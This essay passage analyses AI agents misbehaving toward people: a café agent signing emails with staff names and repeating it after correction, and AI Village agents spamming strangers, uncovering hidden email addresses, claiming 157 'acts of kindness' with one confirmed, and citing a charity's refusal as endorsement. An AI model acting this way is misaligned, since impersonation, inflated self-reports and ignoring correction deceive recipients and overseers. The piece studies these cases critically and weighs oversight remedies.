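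Some of the staff's disapproval may never have reached the agent, Mona. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs on the "Hall of Shame", a shelf where the baristas display Mona's odder purchases, such as 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes ordered for fresh sandwiches. Customers can see the shelf, but an agent gets no information from it unless someone describes it or sends a photo.

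A direct correction didn't always work either. Mona signed emails to the alcohol licensing department with an Andon Labs employee's name, reasoning that officials would answer a person faster. After somebody told it to stop, it used another colleague's name, according to PYMNTS. It may have forgotten the correction or taken it as a ban on using one particular name.

### Why Mona wrote at night and forgot holidays

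The reports are consistent with several explanations for Mona's conduct, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Possible cause | What the reports contain | How Andon Labs could check |
|---|---|---|
| Mona didn't know the norm | No direct evidence | Ask the same model, in a new conversation, when a Swedish manager may message staff |
| Mona lost the information | Andon Labs blames forgotten supply orders on limited memory | See whether the leave request was still in the text available to the model when it made its plans |
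| Nobody told Mona that working hours mattered | The reported instructions don't mention them | Add a line about working hours and count the late messages before and after |

Ignorance of the norm is the least likely cause, because current models predict everyday norms well. A recent Gemini model could very probably explain that Swedish employees dislike work messages at night.

Lost memory fits the holiday requests better. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In an Associated Press report published by PBS, Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs said that once old orders drop out of this window, Mona "completely forgets" them. She was talking about supply orders, but Mona could forget a leave request from three weeks earlier in the same way. If so, Grzelczak had told Mona what it needed to know, and a better understanding of norms wouldn't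 have helped. Andon Labs could keep approved leave in a separate calendar and have the software check it before Mona asks anyone to work.

A lack of memory explains the night messages less well, because an agent with access to a clock can tell that it is two in the morning without remembering anything about Grzelczak. He may have asked Mona to stop and it forgot, but this isn't in the reports.

The instructions are a more likely cause. According to the Associated Press, Andon Labs told Mona to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out operational details on its own and ask for any new tools it needed. The full instructions may have been longer, but none of those reported covers working hours, and being friendly doesn't determine when to send a message. Mona may never have checked who was on shift, just as other agents scheduled Do Not Disturb without looking for alarms.

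Most likely, then, Mona knew the norm about night messages but didn't apply it, lost track of the holidays, and caused the early delivery through bad planning. All three would make a barista think his boss doesn't care about his time off.

Andon Labs does protect its staff in other ways. It formally employs them, and Petersson told AFP that the company would have stepped in if Mona had offered poor pay. Fortune (2026) quotes a similar promise about the company's shop in San Francisco, where another agent manages two workers: "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone." These protections cover pay and legal status, but the reports don't mention a point at which Andon Labs would intervene over messages at night. Petersson said that examining such problems was part of the experiment.

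The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*, a later update on both shops, reports that employees and Andon Labs call the AI managers "kind, but sometimes dumb". The description would fit a manager who forgets holidays, but it doesn't establish whether Mona still writes at night.

### From acts of kindness to unwanted email

Andon Labs' reported instructions did not mention the staff's free time. The AI Village organisers did consider recipients when they requested acts of kindness, since only acts that people confirmed they appreciated would count, but the request also encouraged doing many of them.

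The agents were told to split up and pursue different ideas. Within minutes they had divided up the work, according to AI Digest. Claude Haiku would thank people in the AI community, Claude Opus would email programmers who maintain free software, and Gemini 3 Pro would fix bugs. Haiku sent 24 emails on the first day and Opus sent 11.

To confirm that an email had gone out, the agents looked for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and then checked the Sent folder. This took seconds, whereas confirming that the recipient appreciated the email meant waiting for a reply. By Christmas Day, the agents had counted 157 acts but had received only one confirmed positive response, from a chair-caning business in Canada. Under the organisers' rule, the total should have been about one.

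Willison used the project's logs to reconstruct how one email reached Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. At 18:37 UTC on Christmas Day, Claude Opus 4.5 reported finding Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the URL of a change to Go's code, which reveals a programmer's address even when their profile hides it. Someone who hides their address probably doesn't want email from strangers, but the agents treated a hidden address as a technical obstacle. Six minutes later, Opus reported that it had sent the message. In the log entries Willison published, Opus carefully tracked which fields it had filled in but did not consider whether Pike would want to hear from it.

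Two other programmers complained directly. Guido van Rossum wrote "Stop", and Opus found an email from Dan Abramov saying that spamming people isn't kindness. Abramov asked the agent to tell the whole group and to confirm that it had done so. This sanction was unusually helpful because he named the norm and asked for evidence that the agents had understood it.

It is unclear whether Opus kept sending emails after reading Abramov's complaint. AI Digest's narrative dates the complaint to 18:10 on Christmas Day, 33 minutes before the email to Pike. Van Rossum's reply appears in the same entry, but according to the log, Opus didn't email him until 18:28. He may have been answering a different agent, or the times in the narrative, which a language model wrote, may be wrong.

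### Weak evidence about Christmas

In his public response, Pike attacked the AI industry for its spending, its equipment and its effect on society. He was also angry that a machine had thanked him for "striving for simpler software". He didn't complain about receiving the message on a holiday.

Pike may have received the email on 26 December. Hawking, in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, reports that Pike woke up to it on Christmas Day. But the copy Pike posted shows an arrival time of 5:43 a.m., and Opus sent it at about 18:43 UTC. A clock showing 5:43 a.m. at that moment must have been eleven hours ahead of UTC, where it was already 26 December. The email began "On this Christmas Day". Opus used the date where its own computer was, apparently without checking the date where Pike was.

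The agents didn't choose the date either, since the organisers run the experiment for a few hours every weekday and Christmas Day fell on a Thursday. A person in the same position might still have waited until January to send a thank-you note.

The evidence about unwanted contact is much stronger, because the Christmas emails continued an earlier pattern. According to AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, four Claude agents had already tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. They invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen messages reached anybody. The agents also presented an explicit refusal as an endorsement, which is worse than misreading silence. The charity Heifer International twice declined their offer of a software tool, but one agent told the others that the refusal amounted to "social proof", and the agents then cited Heifer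 as a supporter in email after email.

In the earlier campaign, the agents failed to reach most of the people they tried to contact because they had not yet learned to find real addresses. By Christmas they had, so the same lack of judgement affected more people.

### Approval before contact

On 26 December, the organisers, who had already banned unsolicited email, also barred the agents from commenting on or proposing changes to other people's software projects. The agents complied at once. They wrote a guide to kindness based on consent and built a website where people could ask for help, then requested permission to launch it. They received no answer that day and spent the afternoon checking for one and finishing the site.

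Willison quotes Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, who accepted that the email ban should probably have come during the earlier campaign. Willison first thought the organisers should simply disable the email accounts, but then realised that an agent with a web browser could open a new one, so the organisers would also need to give it instructions.

The project later adopted a stricter system, which Binksmith describes in *How the AI Village works*. Before messaging a stranger, an agent must now submit the recipient and content for a person to approve or reject. The organisers approve only messages that should provide substantial value to the recipient. They introduced the system because agents often overestimated this value or didn't consider it. Agents don't need approval to reply to people who wrote first.

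This bases the decision mainly on the recipient's interests, which few of the tests described earlier do. It could also cover timing if agents had to propose a delivery time and give the recipient's time zone. But it would be hard to use in an office. A manager whose agent sends 200 messages a day would soon approve them without reading them. The manager would also be judging Elin's interests while wanting her signature.

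Requiring approval also partly settles a dispute about the experiment itself. Tekofsky argues in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that standard benchmarks can't show what agents do with a computer, internet access and an open-ended goal. Willison objects to experiments that waste the time of people who never agreed to take part, and thinks that only a person should decide to contact a stranger. If messages need approval, researchers can study what agents try to send without anyone having to receive it, and the rejected requests may be the most informative part of the record.

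### What interviews and news reports leave out

The Team Agent interviews were not designed to measure how often the agent fails. Qadri and colleagues deliberately chose people with both positive and negative views, all from teams that had adopted the agent, and asked them to describe a time when it had helped and a time when it had done harm. If only 1% of the agent's 11,000 responses were badly judged, that would be 110 bad messages, or about five per team, which is enough to account for every complaint in the paper. The same complaints would also be consistent with a rate of 20%. The findings rely on what people remembered, though the researchers suggest using conversation logs to study these problems.

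The press coverage of the café provides less independent evidence than the number of reports suggests. Several outlets reported on Mona, but all the complaints about night messages and forgotten holidays that are attributed to a named person come from Grzelczak. AFP and Euronews also quote the same customer and the same Andon Labs employee in nearly identical words, so their reports probably draw on the same interviews. Andon Labs' own posts may overrepresent failures, because the company set up the café to find out how agents fail and a post about a mishap, such as the exploding eggs, attracts more readers than one about a punctual delivery.

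There is also almost no comparison with people. Human café managers sometimes text their staff at midnight and lose track of leave. The only comparison is Grzelczak's remark that this job is better than his earlier ones, and it isn't about working hours. Schneier wasn't very surprised when agents began emailing him about their security concerns, because people had been doing that for years.

Good conduct is especially hard to see when it consists of doing nothing. If Mona waits until morning to ask about the milk, the barista's sleep isn't interrupted and there is no incident to report to a journalist. Even with a complete log of messages, a reader couldn't tell whether an agent had decided to wait or had nothing to say, unless the log also recorded the decision.

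Binksmith acknowledges that the organisers notice only a fraction of what their agents do, but the project has released more than a year of transcripts to researchers. A researcher could draw a random sample of the agents' messages to people and work out the date and local time at which each arrived. If none of 300 such messages had arrived at night, the researcher could be about 95% confident that the true share of messages arriving at night was below 1%. To check Mona's messages, Andon Labs would need only the times of Mona's Slack messages and the baristas' shifts.
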